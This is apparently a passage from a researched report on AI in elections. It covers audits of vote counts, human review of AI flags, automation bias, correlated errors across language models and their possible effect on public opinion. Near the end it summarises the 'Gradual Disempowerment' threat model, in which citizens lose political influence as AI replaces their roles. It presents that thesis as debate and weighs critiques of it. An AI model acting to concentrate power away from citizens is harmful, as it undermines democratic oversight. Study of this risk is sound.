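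A voting computer that stores votes only in its memory is not software-independent. If a fault moves 1,000 votes from one candidate to another, the memory will contain a consistent but wrong result, and a recount will produce the same numbers. A scanner that counts paper ballots can be software-independent, because people can count the paper again. Rivest and Wack called a system strongly software-independent if officials can both detect such an error and correct the outcome without a new election.

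The test requires only that people could detect an error, so a system passes in principle even if the authority stores the ballots and never looks at them, and a wrong result may still stand. The paper must also be good evidence. Indonesian staff normally correct a mistake on a form by crossing out the number, writing the right one and initialling it. Sirekap could not read these corrections, so staff used correction fluid on forms they were going to photograph. Correction fluid hides the original number, which crossing out leaves visible. The commission thus made its paper record slightly worse so that Sirekap could read it, although the record was supposed to be a check on Sirekap.

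### Risk-limiting audits

A risk-limiting audit checks the machine's result, usually without recounting every ballot. People inspect randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the reported winner if that candidate lost. A limit of 5% therefore doesn't mean that the result has a 5% chance of being wrong.

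The simplest version, ballot polling, needs no information from the machine except its totals. A method that Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012, called BRAVO, works as follows for two candidates with reported shares of 55% and 45%:

1. Start with the number 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, multiply the number by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1. If it is for the loser, multiply by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.
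3. Stop and confirm the result when the number reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

If the election was really a tie, half the ballots multiply the number by 1.1 and half by 0.9, so on average it does not grow. It behaves like the coins of a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the number is even less likely to grow that much.

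If the reported shares are right, the number grows. Each ballot adds an average of 0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.0050 to its logarithm, which has to reach ln(20) ≈ 3.00. The audit can therefore expect to inspect about 600 ballots. For a close race, a good approximation is

expected ballots ≈ 2 × ln(1/risk limit) / margin²

With a margin of 0.10 and a risk limit of 0.05, this gives 599. The precise average is slightly higher, at about 608, because the last ballot usually takes the number a little past 20. The cost rises steeply as the margin shrinks:

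| Reported margin (percentage points) | Ballots expected at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 150 |
| 10 | 600 |
| 2 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 60,000 |

The size of the electorate hardly affects the expected number of ballots in the sample. The formula assumes two candidates, no invalid ballots, accurate reported shares and an equal chance of selection for every ballot. If 5% of ballots were blank, the expected number would rise to about 630. Any one audit may need far fewer or far more than 600 ballots. Sampling does not help if somebody has removed or replaced ballots, so officials also need secure storage and a complete list of where the ballots are.

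An audit can be much shorter if officials can match each paper ballot to the machine's record of it. When a machine gives one candidate's vote to another, the margin moves by two votes, so such errors would have to affect at least 5% of ballots to create a false 10-point lead. If 5% of the records were wrong, a random sample of 59 ballots would miss every error less than 5% of the time (0.95^59). Albania's camera system would need to keep a record of each ballot for officials to do this. In a small municipality, a full hand count might still be simpler, since each mayoral race would need its own sample and a close race could require checking most of the ballots.

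### The German voting-computer judgment

Statistical audits require most citizens to trust a calculation they may not understand. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed a similar problem on 3 March 2009. About two million Germans had voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 federal election. The machines stored votes only electronically. Voters could see that the machine had accepted their vote, and officials could print the totals, but nobody could check whether the totals matched the votes cast.

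The judges held that elections must be public so that citizens can satisfy themselves that power has been transferred correctly. Where voting computers are used, citizens must therefore be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge. Official tests of sample machines could not replace this check, and the wish for a quick result did not justify giving it up. The court let the 2005 result stand, since there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them.

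The judgment did not ban voting computers. The court mentioned machines that also produce a paper record voters can see before casting their vote, and systems that scan paper ballots. It asked that people be able to check the result. This is a narrower demand than public justification, the idea that people subject to a decision should receive reasons they can accept.

By this standard, Sirekap's website had one strength. Anyone who can read numbers could compare the photograph with the figure beside it, which is how people found so many errors, even though nobody could see why the software read 84 as 884. It is harder to say whether a risk-limiting audit meets the standard. Citizens can watch officials draw ballots and read them out, and they can multiply by 1.1 and 0.9, but understanding why the audit may stop at 20 takes some probability theory. To satisfy the German court, an election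 authority could let citizens request a full hand count, though nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

### Wrong figures and public trust

An election authority can count every vote correctly and still lose trust if it publishes bad preliminary figures. Indonesians saw Sirekap's numbers from election night, but the official result came five weeks later, after screenshots showing 884 votes had circulated widely. An extra 800 votes looks like fraud to someone who does not know how character recognition fails, and a later, unexplained drop can look like a cover-up. The commission's chair apologised on 16 February and denied any intention to manipulate the result, but the website continued to show vote totals for more than two weeks.

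Hadar Nafis Gumay, who helped start JagaSuara, argued that closing the display of figures in March denied the public information and was one reason Sirekap failed. He and DKPP concluded that the errors had caused public confusion or unrest. Neither measured trust, so it is hard to say how much Sirekap affected trust in an election that was already controversial for other reasons. Accuracy alone may not be enough to secure trust. In Albania, the AI-assisted results closely matched the hand count, but party representatives still encouraged the commission to delay releasing them, for fear that they would create distrust in the technology.

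Kisworo's solution was to verify figures before publishing them. This takes time, and JagaSuara found that stricter checks had slowed Sirekap. One compromise would be to publish every photograph immediately but hold back the numbers until a member of the polling staff had typed them in and the software had produced the same reading. To avoid automation bias, the person would have to type the numbers before seeing the software's reading. If the software misread 7% of numbers and people mistyped 1%, both would get the same number wrong only 0.07% of the time, and even then they would rarely make the same mistake. They would disagree on roughly 8% of numbers, or some 200,000 of the 2.5 million presidential totals, and a second person would have to check those against the photographs.

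## How do election offices use AI, and does human review catch its mistakes?

Few election offices use AI to count votes. Most offices that have adopted AI use it for drafting, scheduling and note-taking, and have staff check the output. Authorities with more ambitious systems also rely on human review. In experiments and field studies, reviewers have caught many mistakes when they could see evidence that didn't come from the software, but there is very little data on how often reviewers in election offices catch mistakes.

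### Adoption figures and where they come from

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026*, 16% of American local election officials said they used AI in their work. The share was 5% in 2024 and 8% in the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025*. The most common uses were drafting social media posts and making graphics.

The rise since 2025 is too large to be sampling error, which is about three percentage points in each survey. The level is less certain because fewer than one in ten officials responded: the Brennan Center emailed 8,760, and 834 answered online. It weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but this would not correct the results if people who are comfortable with technology were more likely to reply.

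The worldwide figure is much less reliable. Fernández Gibaja (2025) wrote in *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* that nearly one in three electoral authorities already use AI. He runs International IDEA's digital programme, and his figure probably comes from surveys at its regional workshops. International IDEA's *What Have we Learned About AI in Elections?* reports that a third of participating organisations used AI, but these included civil society groups as well as election authorities. All of them had chosen to attend a workshop on AI, so they are not a representative sample of the world's election authorities. Fewer than one in five respondents said their organisation had a human rights or ethics review for new technology, and that share may be even lower among authorities with less interest in AI.

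Staff may also use AI before their employer has a policy on it. When the Philippine election commission surveyed its staff in 2025, more than 1,000 replied and nearly half said they used AI in their daily work. In February 2026, the commission was still planning its rules on human oversight, according to International IDEA.

### Office work in the United States

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's case studies of March 2026 describe several uses besides the social media calendar. One office gave an AI system a spreadsheet of poll workers' skills and preferences and asked it to assign shifts. The schedule had to balance the political parties at each location and keep apart people who could not work together. The first attempt was poor, but later ones improved after staff refined their instructions and how they entered the data. During a new primary, another office used the forecasting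 model it had tested on past ones to predict turnout from the first day's figures. A third used AI to turn its manuals into training modules for particular jobs, with quiz questions about provisional ballots.

How hard these outputs are to review depends on the task. A spreadsheet formula can confirm that every polling place has workers from both parties. Officials can spot a bad turnout forecast within days. Training material takes longer to check, because someone who knows the local rules has to read all of it.

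Minutes are even harder to check. A reader might notice the transcript's inappropriate words, which nobody had spoken, because they were out of place, but would be less likely to notice a plausible invented sentence. The transcription tools also misheard election terms and confused speakers with similar voices. Staff made sure that the minutes gave the motions word for word, but checking everything else would mean listening to the whole recording.

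The Commission suggests starting with tasks such as internal emails and draft posts, and warns against starting with legal determinations or mission-critical processes. It wants a person to review every output. It also tells offices never to enter personal information, including voter registration records, which rules out using an ordinary chatbot to check the voter roll. The scheduling example could break this rule, since a list of poll workers who don't get along is personal information if it includes their names. An office could replace the names with numbers.

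The Commission gives no error rates or estimate of the hours saved, so its case studies do not show whether review worked or was worth the effort. In a survey of local government employees described by ICMA, an association of local government managers, 28% said that AI results were rarely or never reviewed. The survey was not specifically about election offices.

### Australia's arrangement

According to International IDEA, the Australian Electoral Commission has ruled out using AI for voting, counting, the electoral roll, electoral boundaries and decisions about enforcement. Australians vote on paper and officials count the ballots by hand. Software scans the more complicated Senate ballots, on which voters rank their preferences, but it follows fixed rules and people verify all its results.

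Staff use AI to review computer code and help with office documents. About 200 of them are testing a licensed version of Microsoft 365 Copilot and answer a short survey about it every four to six weeks. A committee of senior executives must approve each tool.

Government policy requires the Australian Electoral Commission to publish a statement about its use of AI and update it at least once a year. The February 2026 version of its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* reports that all staff now have a chat version of Copilot, which the September 2025 version did not mention, so comparing the two shows that use has expanded. Two people are formally responsible for AI at the Commission. The head of the Enterprise Transformation Group is the accountable official, and the chief information officer also serves as Chief AI Officer.

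However, the statement covers only AI, so it does not describe the rule-based software that scans Senate ballots. People verify that software's output, but in West Bengal fixed rules flagged millions of voters, and a duty to disclose only "AI" might not have covered those rules. Agencies may also ignore a duty to disclose. MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reports that only four of 23 Australian agencies authorised to use automated decision-making had disclosed it as required.

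The next test of the arrangement will probably involve voters directly. Staff are not allowed to use AI in any interaction with the public, but the Commission is exploring AI agents that would answer voters' questions and direct them to services. Officials would still decide who is entitled to vote.

### Nigeria's registration checks

Nigeria's election commission uses facial recognition, as part of a wider biometric system, to look for people who have registered more than once. After a registration drive in 2021–22, the system processed about 12.3 million new registrations and identified more than 2.78 million invalid ones (23%). According to International IDEA, the software only flags suspected duplicates. An authorised officer makes the decision, and the commission records the officer's name and the time. The check happens before new voters receive their cards, so it puts fewer established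 voters at risk than West Bengal's did, though an applicant rejected by mistake still cannot vote.

It is hard to tell how much the officers' review changed. International IDEA describes the 2.78 million as entries that needed review, but it cites a 2022 news report headlined "INEC delists 2.78m registrants". Either the figure counts only the flags that officers confirmed, or officers confirmed almost every flag. The commission could settle this by publishing how many flags its officers rejected.

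Nigeria also uses AI to check that the figures uploaded from each polling unit match the official result sheet. In the 2023 election, a configuration error stopped the presidential results from uploading to the public website. Biometric Update reports that Commonwealth observers thought inadequate testing and limited staff training had probably contributed to the failures of the website and some voter identification devices.

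The United Nations published guidance in June 2026 for authorities considering such systems. The guidance, *From Promise to Practice* (2026) by the UN's development agency (UNDP), urges them to build political and public consensus, especially if a system affects people's rights or is highly autonomous. UNDP's event notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (2026), warns that authorities are adopting AI without that consensus, solid technical skills or clear accountability. At the launch, the UN's head of political affairs said that the guidance did not endorse AI for every context and that human oversight "must remain essential" (DiCarlo, *USG DiCarlo calls for responsible use of AI to strengthen trust*, 2026).

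### Experiments on human review

Election authorities and the UN rely on human review, but laboratory evidence suggests that people can miss problems a computer doesn't flag. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually told them when to respond. They missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without the computer missed 3% of those events. Both groups could see accurate gauges. A clerk who looks only at flagged records could miss duplicates in the same way.

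Experiments with officials have produced more reassuring results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked 1,345 Dutch civil servants to make a decision about teachers' contracts and gave them a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Two earlier rounds, with 605 and 904 other participants, had the same result. This is good evidence that officials do not treat an algorithm as a special authority, but it does not show that they check advice properly, because they might accept a human expert's mistakes just as readily. The civil servants may also have been more careful than usual, because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud.

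In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a real judge saw an algorithm's risk scores before deciding on bail. The results, reported in 2023, also showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A judge who mostly disregards the scores is unlikely to over-rely on them, but also gains little from them when they are right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 instances, but the difference is statistically clear. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Human review can therefore also introduce errors, such as when an election officer dismisses a correct flag and leaves a duplicate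 on the voter roll.

General lessons about AI may not stop staff from trusting it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, the people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it cannot show that a short course would do harm. But an election office should test staff on real errors before and after a course to see whether it helped.

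These experiments do not give a single rate that an election authority could apply to its own staff. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with new AI tools, but its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. Even a low rate would matter on a large roll. If software wrongly flags 90,000 eligible voters and reviewers uphold 5% of those flags, 4,500 people will lose their place on the roll.

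### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He found that the policies assumed people could spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggested that people often could not. An agency can then cite human review to justify using a flawed system that it could not otherwise defend. If the system harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer who approved the output.

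West Bengal fits this argument well. The Election Commission of India defended its flags by saying that officers considered each notice, but officers described signing them in bulk. *Computer Says No* (2021) also describes people passing responsibility in the other direction, when they come to regard a decision as the software's, and links this to the mental shortcuts behind automation bias. If the agency blames the officer and the officer blames the software, a voter may find nobody who will take responsibility for the decision.

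Green's critics can point to cases in which review worked. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child abuse hotline where staff used risk scores to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each case, which may explain how they recognised the errors. The staff were dealing with real families, although this was not a randomised experiment.

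Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. This suggests that review is more likely to help when an experienced official edits a draft notice than when a temporary worker judges a stranger's voter record.

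Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit its case for public approval. This is a reasonable demand for software that could cause people to lose their vote, though it would be excessive for a social media calendar. Evidence like the hotline study could help an agency meet it.

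### How many hours review takes

An authority can calculate its reviewers' workload before it switches the software on. If each of 100,000 flags takes ten minutes to review, the work takes a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can contribute 240 hours in six weeks, so the authority would need about 70 people:

| Time per flag | Hours for 100,000 flags | Reviewers needed for six weeks |
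|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | 389 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 3,333 | 14 |
| 10 minutes | 16,667 | 70 |
| 30 minutes | 50,000 | 209 |

These figures leave out breaks, training, hearings and appeals. At ten minutes each, Nigeria's 2.78 million entries would have taken about 463,000 hours.

It is safer to start from the number of reviewers and work out how many flags they can handle:

maximum flags = reviewers × hours each × 60 / minutes per flag

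In six weeks, 20 reviewers can check at most 28,800 flags at ten minutes each. If the software produces 100,000, the authority can hire more people, allow more time or tighten the rules so that they flag fewer eligible voters. Otherwise, reviewers will have less than three minutes per flag and will have to skip checks, however conscientious they are.

Mexico's election authority receives up to 2,000 letters a day and uses AI to sort them and draft replies. According to International IDEA, the legal department reviews every output. If each review takes five minutes, a day with 2,000 letters requires 167 hours of review, a full day's work for 21 people. AI could still save a lot of time if writing a reply from scratch takes 20 minutes.

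### Loss of skill and fallback procedures

Reviewers may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 medical study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which covered doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

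Some skills decline faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position.

It is still conjecture that election staff lose skills in this way, but it is plausible because elections are infrequent and staff have few chances to practise. If the pilots are a guide, an officer who relies on flags might still be able to read an old voter roll but become slower to recognise that two differently spelled names belong to one person. Losing the ability to write a social media post would matter much less because it is easy to relearn.

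Fallback procedures can disappear even if staff keep their skills. An authority may stop printing the paper roll, close a telephone line or stop letting local officers correct spellings. According to International IDEA, Estonia's State Electoral Office wants any AI service for voters to run alongside its call centre and email, and to pass dissatisfied users to a person. Australia has a stronger safeguard against losing the skill of hand counting, because it counts by hand at every election.

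A fallback that lets officials skip an identity check whenever a device fails gives dishonest officials a reason to report false failures. Nigeria's Electoral Act of 2022 instead requires officials to cancel the vote at a polling unit if a voter identification device fails and they cannot replace it. They must hold the vote again within 24 hours if that unit's votes could affect the outcome. This prevents officials from using a reported failure to skip the check, but a broken device can stop people from voting that day. A paper procedure that party witnesses can observe could be a compromise.

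### What useful review requires

Reviewers need enough time, and an authority can estimate how much by timing careful staff on a sample of real cases. People rely more on the machine when they are tired or overloaded. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, and *Computer Says No* cites evidence that reducing mental workload lowers automation bias.

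Having time to review a record helps little if the reviewer has no evidence independent of the software. If software misreads a voter's age and the reviewer sees only the misread number, the reviewer will probably repeat the mistake. The reviewer needs the original page or the voter's own document, and should ideally form a view before seeing why the software flagged the record. Mixing in some records that the software did not flag would also help, because reviewers could no longer assume that every record they saw was suspicious, and they might find problems that the software had missed.

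Officers also need the authority to reject flags. In West Bengal, the personal risk fell only on officers who dropped a flag. An election authority could correct this by asking officers for a short written reason whether they uphold a flag or reject it. Accountability has been found to reduce automation bias, but it must cover both wrongly upheld and wrongly rejected flags, or officers will choose the answer that is safer for themselves.

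Finally, the authority has to measure errors. The parallel hand count in Albania's pilot was a better check than the share of flags that reviewers reject, which is not enough on its own. If reviewers reject only 2% of flags, the software may be very accurate or the reviewers may be approving everything. The rare revisions on Habermolt are just as ambiguous.

For voter rolls, the authority could add records with known answers to each reviewer's queue, including eligible voters who were wrongly flagged. A reviewer who wrongly upheld 1% of such flags would have only a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99^300), so a perfect score would be good evidence of an error rate below 1%. Testing for a rate below 5% would take only 60 such records. The authority should run this test before it sends any notices, so it can correct wrong flags without troubling voters.

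## Who gains authority when a few AI systems organise public debate?

When AI organises public debate, whoever controls the steps that nobody checks gains authority over what counts as public opinion. Public bodies usually keep control of the question and the closing date. Software vendors and the training of their models have more influence over how people's views are grouped and worded. An election office can test its own reviewers, but it cannot tell from its own records whether dozens of other public bodies depend on the same model. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so having several suppliers does not guarantee variety. There is still little evidence that any of this has changed people's opinions.

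### Five choices that shape a debate

A public debate passes through at least five choices before it reaches a decision-maker:

| Choice | Who usually determines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The public body | A council asks when to close a street, not whether to |
| Selecting contributions | The public body's moderators, or the vendor's rule for what to show | Moderators in Bowling Green removed about 2,000 of the first 5,500 statements |
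| Grouping them | The vendor's method, or the model's training if the model names the themes | One model found 137 themes in a set of comments and another found 237 |
| Wording the summary | The model's training, within the vendor's instructions | Bowling Green's short topic summaries mentioned no disagreements |
| Closing the debate | The public body, unless the vendor has fixed the number of rounds | Every completed round of the Habermas Machine produced a winning statement |

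The vendor's influence over which statements people see is easy to overlook. Residents of Bowling Green voted on an average of 131 of the final 3,940 statements, so the rule that chose which ones to show them mattered a great deal. A public body can ask the vendor to publish or change such a rule. It has less control over a model's training, which neither may be able to inspect.

Public bodies can take back some control over how answers are grouped. Officials who use the UK government's Consult tool approve the list of themes before the model labels any answers. Control over wording is harder to take back, because an official who edits a draft summary sees what the model included but not what it left out.

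*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that where generative AI is a central source of knowledge, it will largely set the baseline of democratic deliberation, and that regulators have no editorial checkpoint to control and no single decision to review. The second claim fits millions of private chatbot conversations fairly well, but it is less true of a consultation, where officials approve themes and sign off a summary, and a court or journalist can ask to see both.

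### Errors that many organisations share

Suppose that 100 councils consult on street closures, and a few residents in each place raise the same point about ambulance access. If every council has its own readers, who overlook the point 10% of the time, about ten councils will miss it. If all 100 use one model that has a 10% chance of overlooking this kind of point everywhere, there is a 90% chance that no council misses it and a 10% chance that they all do. The average is ten councils in both cases, but only the shared model creates a real risk that all 100 reports omit the point, in which case comparing one council's report with another's would not reveal the omission.

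Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think using one algorithm everywhere is less dangerous than critics suppose. Writing mainly about hiring, they point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. A shared algorithm may also make bias easier to find and correct. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information that several different ones would capture. Combining several algorithms into one system would solve this in principle, but they are unsure whether that is practical.

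A combination also helps only if its parts fail on different cases, which chatbots that share a supplier of election data may not do.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, showed why independent errors are valuable. His theorem covers an odd number of people who vote on two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and nobody's errors depend on anyone else's. The more people vote, the more likely the majority is to be right, and in a very large group it is almost certain to be.

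If 101 independent citizens are each right 60% of the time, the chance that at least 51 are right is

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

If all of them instead follow one AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, each citizen becomes more accurate. But the majority is then right only 80% of the time, because they are all wrong whenever the adviser is.

Citizens might also follow the adviser only some of the time. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, describes a standard way to model this, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with a certain probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. With an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the results for 101 citizens are:

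| How often each citizen follows the adviser | Chance that one citizen is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 62% | 96% |
| One time in six | 63% | 90% |
| 25% of the time | 65% | 83% |
| 50% of the time | 70% | 80% |
| Always | 80% | 80% |

The threshold is one in six because citizens can outvote a wrong adviser only while more than half of them get the answer right. If each follows the adviser a fraction *f* of the time, this requires 0.6 × (1 − *f*) > 0.5, so *f* must be below 1/6. Below that level, a large enough electorate will almost always be right, but above it, the majority in a very large electorate will be right only when the adviser is, which is 80% of the time. A group of 101 can do slightly better than that because it sometimes outvotes a wrong adviser by chance.

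The comparison depends on how often each citizen is right. If each were right only 52% of the time, a majority vote among 101 independent citizens would be right about 66% of the time, and they would do better to follow the adviser. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether closing a street will reduce accidents. It does not cover whether fewer accidents are worth the inconvenience to shopkeepers.

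Real citizens have never been independent of one another, because they watch the same broadcasts, follow the same parties and talk to each other. Karge shows that if the opinion leader is no more accurate than the voters, the correlation between two people's votes equals the square of how often they follow the leader. If they follow the leader one time in six, the correlation is about 0.03. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. The two measures are not quite the same, but they suggest that people's judgements in ordinary crowds are far more dependent on each other than the theorem allows.

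So the 98% is an ideal, and AI would mostly replace older kinds of dependence, which could still make matters worse. If half the citizens follow one newspaper and half another, the two papers' mistakes will sometimes cancel out, which can't happen if everyone follows a single adviser.

### How similar the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models share errors. It examines 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another leaderboard's data, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

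Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models' errors were also more alike, even across companies. The models tested are now old, but this pattern gives little reason to expect newer ones to differ more. Part of the agreement may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares AI models with people. The models' choices were substantially more alike than people's when nothing rewarded participants for agreeing or disagreeing. People did far better than the models when the task rewarded choosing differently from others.

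The evidence about open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described the answers as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, along with many less common images. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

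Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the standard of comparison in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two texts about time will look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas exceeded the paper's threshold for similarity. The paper's own pairs exceeded it two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But the paper collected no human answers, so nobody can say how much of the similarity is peculiar to AI. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions made answers more varied, and any organiser could do that without retraining a model.

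Metaphors are a distant proxy for political opinions. More directly, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models simulating different social groups gave much less varied opinions than real people and overestimated how common each group's main view was. AI representatives on Habermolt also wrote similar opinions for different users.

However, similar models do not necessarily give every user the same opinion. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models adapt strongly to users' stated political preferences. A conservative and a socialist could therefore disagree more after using the same chatbot, while both picking up the same factual mistake from it.

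### Influence on users' opinions

Errors that AI models share will affect public opinion only if people adopt them. Spiro tested whether people do so using 179 questions on the online forecasting platform Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what language models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth. After accounting for this, Spiro found no statistically significant evidence that the models had influenced people.

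The result is weak evidence of no influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Metaculus forecasters are also among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot, since their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of the three models tested.

Spiro also reports that the three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 and concludes that they act like a "single oracle". That overstates the finding. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so the same outcome is part of every model's error. Two models that chose forecasts between 0 and 1 independently and at random would still have errors with a correlation of 0.75 on questions where either outcome was equally likely:

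(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Here 1/4 is the variance of the outcome and 1/12 is the variance of a random forecast. The models did better than random guessing, so their baseline would be different, but zero is clearly the wrong baseline for 0.77. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this problem.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han cite a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI chatbot substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. They suggest that models might draw people towards mainstream beliefs more generally, but leave this as a question for research. This would be welcome when the mainstream is right, but harmful when a minority has noticed something others have missed.

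People may also stop looking for alternatives. In *The Synthetic Public*, Feofanov (2026) argues that AI search tools have gone from listing sources, as a librarian would, to being "arbiters of facts". A Pew Research Center study, cited by Sorota in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, partly supports this. It found that when Google showed an AI summary above its results, users opened far fewer links and often ended their search there. This shows that many people see only the summary, but it doesn't show whether they believe it.

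### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which implies that citizens could lose influence even if every summary of their views were accurate. They argue that states serve people partly because citizens can vote and protest, and partly because states need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, states will need citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect voting and protest to become less effective as well.

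They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Tax:** A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies' profits has less reason to educate its people or keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which live on oil income and can afford to be less responsive to citizens.
- **Security:** Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats its people risks losing their loyalty. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce that risk.
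- **Law:** If AI drafts and interprets legislation, the law may become too complicated for people to use or challenge without AI.

Elections could continue and politicians would still formally decide, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Public consultations would matter less because the state would no longer depend on public cooperation. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from AI would have more money to influence it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues believe the public's loss of influence could become permanent, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

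Pensioners complicate this argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments in many democracies try not to offend them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's work. Norway also complicates the argument, as it has earned large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still taxes its workers. Both cases suggest that votes and institutions can protect people who contribute little, but neither shows that they could do so if hardly anyone contributed.

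*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A gradual loss would give people time to react. Voters who lose their jobs before they lose their political influence could demand higher taxes on AI companies or a legal minimum of human staff in the police and courts. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such demands would succeed against richer opponents, but do not show that the demands must fail.

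The argument can also distract from the people who gain power in the meantime. In West Bengal, software that mostly applied fixed rules gave an election commission more power over voters. The officials who commission a system and the companies that sell it are usually the first to gain from delegation.

### Who owns the tools

Political-economy critics of AI in citizens' assemblies focus on who benefits from it. They object to treating democracy's difficulties as technical problems of scale, speed, translation and moderation. In their view, the real problem is that assemblies bring people together as isolated individuals, chosen by lottery, and leave out the unions, parties and movements through which people without money have usually gained power. AI would increase the number of participants without changing this.

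It would also give private companies a larger role. Consultancies sell assemblies to governments, and AI makes their work cheaper. Critics argue that technology companies gain a reputation for listening to citizens while a few of them own the systems the process depends on. Some researchers who promote AI-assisted deliberation have worked with these companies. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, for example, advised an OpenAI programme on democratic input in 2023, although she has also said that such companies' incentives conflict with the common good.

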